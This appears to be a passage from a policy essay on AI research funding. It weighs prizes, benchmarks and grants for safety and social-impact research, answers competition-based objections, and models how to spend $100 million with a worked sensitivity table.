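The best-known precedent for research prizes is a series of driverless car races run by the Pentagon's DARPA. According to *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016), university teams won, and the races helped bring in large corporate investment. DARPA later held a contest for humanoid robots, and Google bought the winner of one round. So prizes can draw talent and private money into a field, but both contests rewarded capabilities that companies already expected to sell.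 A prize for finding out how chatbots affect lonely teenagers would attract no such investors, so its funder would have to cover more of the cost.

Prizes also need a goal that judges can confirm has been met. Judges can easily see whether a car has completed a course, but it is much harder to tell whether a tool has improved people's working lives. Cuéllar and colleagues would use randomised trials wherever mistakes could hurt people, and would keep monitoring tools after their release. That solves most of the problem for health or education, but makes the contests slow and expensive.

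A goal can be the wrong one even if it is measured well. Cuéllar and colleagues point out that higher productivity creates jobs only where demand grows a lot as prices fall. The United States had 11 times as many programmers in 2020 as in 1970, despite large productivity gains, while farm jobs fell to a quarter of their 1940 level. A prize for productivity alone would reward both outcomes equally.

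A benchmark is a shared test that lets researchers compare systems. Benchmarks cost less than prizes because developers compete on well-known ones without being paid. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, has proposed benchmarks built around the public interest. The competition to recognise disabled people's speech, described earlier, shows how much a common test can achieve once somebody has paid to collect the data. Critics usually worry that developers will learn to pass the test without making their systems more useful, so whoever runs a benchmark has to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

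### The case against moving money

Some people oppose moving the money at all, most commonly because of competition between countries. They argue that if American developers or agencies put a third of their effort into safety, China might overtake them, and people would end up living with technology from a less careful country. In their view, public money should therefore go to whatever keeps the lead. Recent American budget proposals fit this view, since they include new supercomputers for AI and cuts to much of the research closest to people. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, also reject the premise that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity.

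The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has room to slow down. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so China might steal the results of racing ahead. These are estimates by people who favour slowing down, and a year is not long. The competitive argument is much stronger against cutting frontier computing than against redirecting grants, because moving $100 million of public money from vision research to social-impact research would hardly affect companies that spend tens of billions.

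Defenders of basic capability research make a better case. Brundage and Bryson describe American public funding for AI as fairly general-purpose, supporting methods and people that almost any industry can use. It paid for the graduate research of Google's founders and for the work that led to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Nobody could have justified either by naming a societal need. An agency that reserved a third of its budget for problems it could already name might prevent the next such discovery, and companies won't take over research whose results anyone can use.

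The usual answer is that companies now pay for so much capability research that public money adds little. This is convincing for large language models in English, but much less so for research that companies neglect, such as translation for languages spoken by many people with little money, or methods that need far less computing. An earmark that took money from that research would leave society worse served. A careful earmark would take money from projects that companies are likely to fund anyway, although officials would have to guess which ones.

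A third objection, that it is too early for governments to steer AI, is less convincing now than it was in 2016, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it was much too early to think about regulation. Brundage and Bryson replied that year that governments were already steering AI through what they chose to fund, and that policy often matters most while a technology is young.

### How to spend $100 million

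Suppose a foundation has $100 million and must choose between three of these instruments: grants for safety research, a prize for solving a safety problem, and paying for Stanford-style reviews of other funders' AI grants. To compare them, let *k* be the value to society of a dollar of safety research divided by that of a dollar of ordinary AI research. The benefit of each, measured in dollars of ordinary research, is then:

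grants = $100 million × share that nobody else would have funded × *k*

prize = $100 million × useful work per prize dollar × share that is new × *k*

reviews = number of reviews × size of grant × share of projects that change × improvement in value

The following starting values are invented, except for the 58%, which comes from Stanford's survey:

- A dollar of safety research is worth twice as much as a dollar of ordinary research (*k* = 2).
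- Other funders would have paid for a quarter of the grant projects.
- Each prize dollar draws $1.50 of useful work from the teams, who would have done 60% of it anyway.
- A review costs $5,000, so the money pays for 20,000 of them, on grants that average $500,000.
- Reviews change 58% of projects and make those projects 2% more valuable.

| Assumption changed | Grants ($ million) | Prize ($ million) | Reviews ($ million) |
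|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 120 | 116 |
| Others would have funded half of the grant projects | 100 | 120 | 116 |
| Teams would have done only 30% of the prize work anyway | 150 | 210 | 116 |
| Safety research is worth no more than ordinary research | 75 | 60 | 116 |
| Reviews make changed projects 3% more valuable | 150 | 120 | 174 |
| Reviews really change only 29% of projects | 150 | 120 | 58 |

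Grants do best under the initial assumptions, but each of the other instruments comes out ahead under some plausible alternative. The value of safety research, *k*, matters most to the choice between grants and reviews. If *k* is below about 1.55, the foundation should pay for reviews, whose return doesn't depend on *k* because they improve research that somebody else is funding. A foundation that worries about extinction will probably use a much higher value and choose between grants and a prize. It should then check whether the field has $100 million worth of good projects ready, since a shortage would lower the return on grants.

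The calculation favors reviews most by assuming that 20,000 of them could be done. American agencies awarded roughly 3,000 AI grants a year between 2017 and 2023, so it would take almost seven years of grants to reach that number, and Stanford's panel completed only 41 reviews in its first year. Finding enough professors to do the reviews could be harder than finding the money.

The 2% improvement is the least certain number in the table, and a funder could test it cheaply. The funder could send a random half of 400 proposals to a review panel, then have judges rate the finished projects without knowing which had been reviewed. At $5,000 each, the 200 reviews would cost $1 million.
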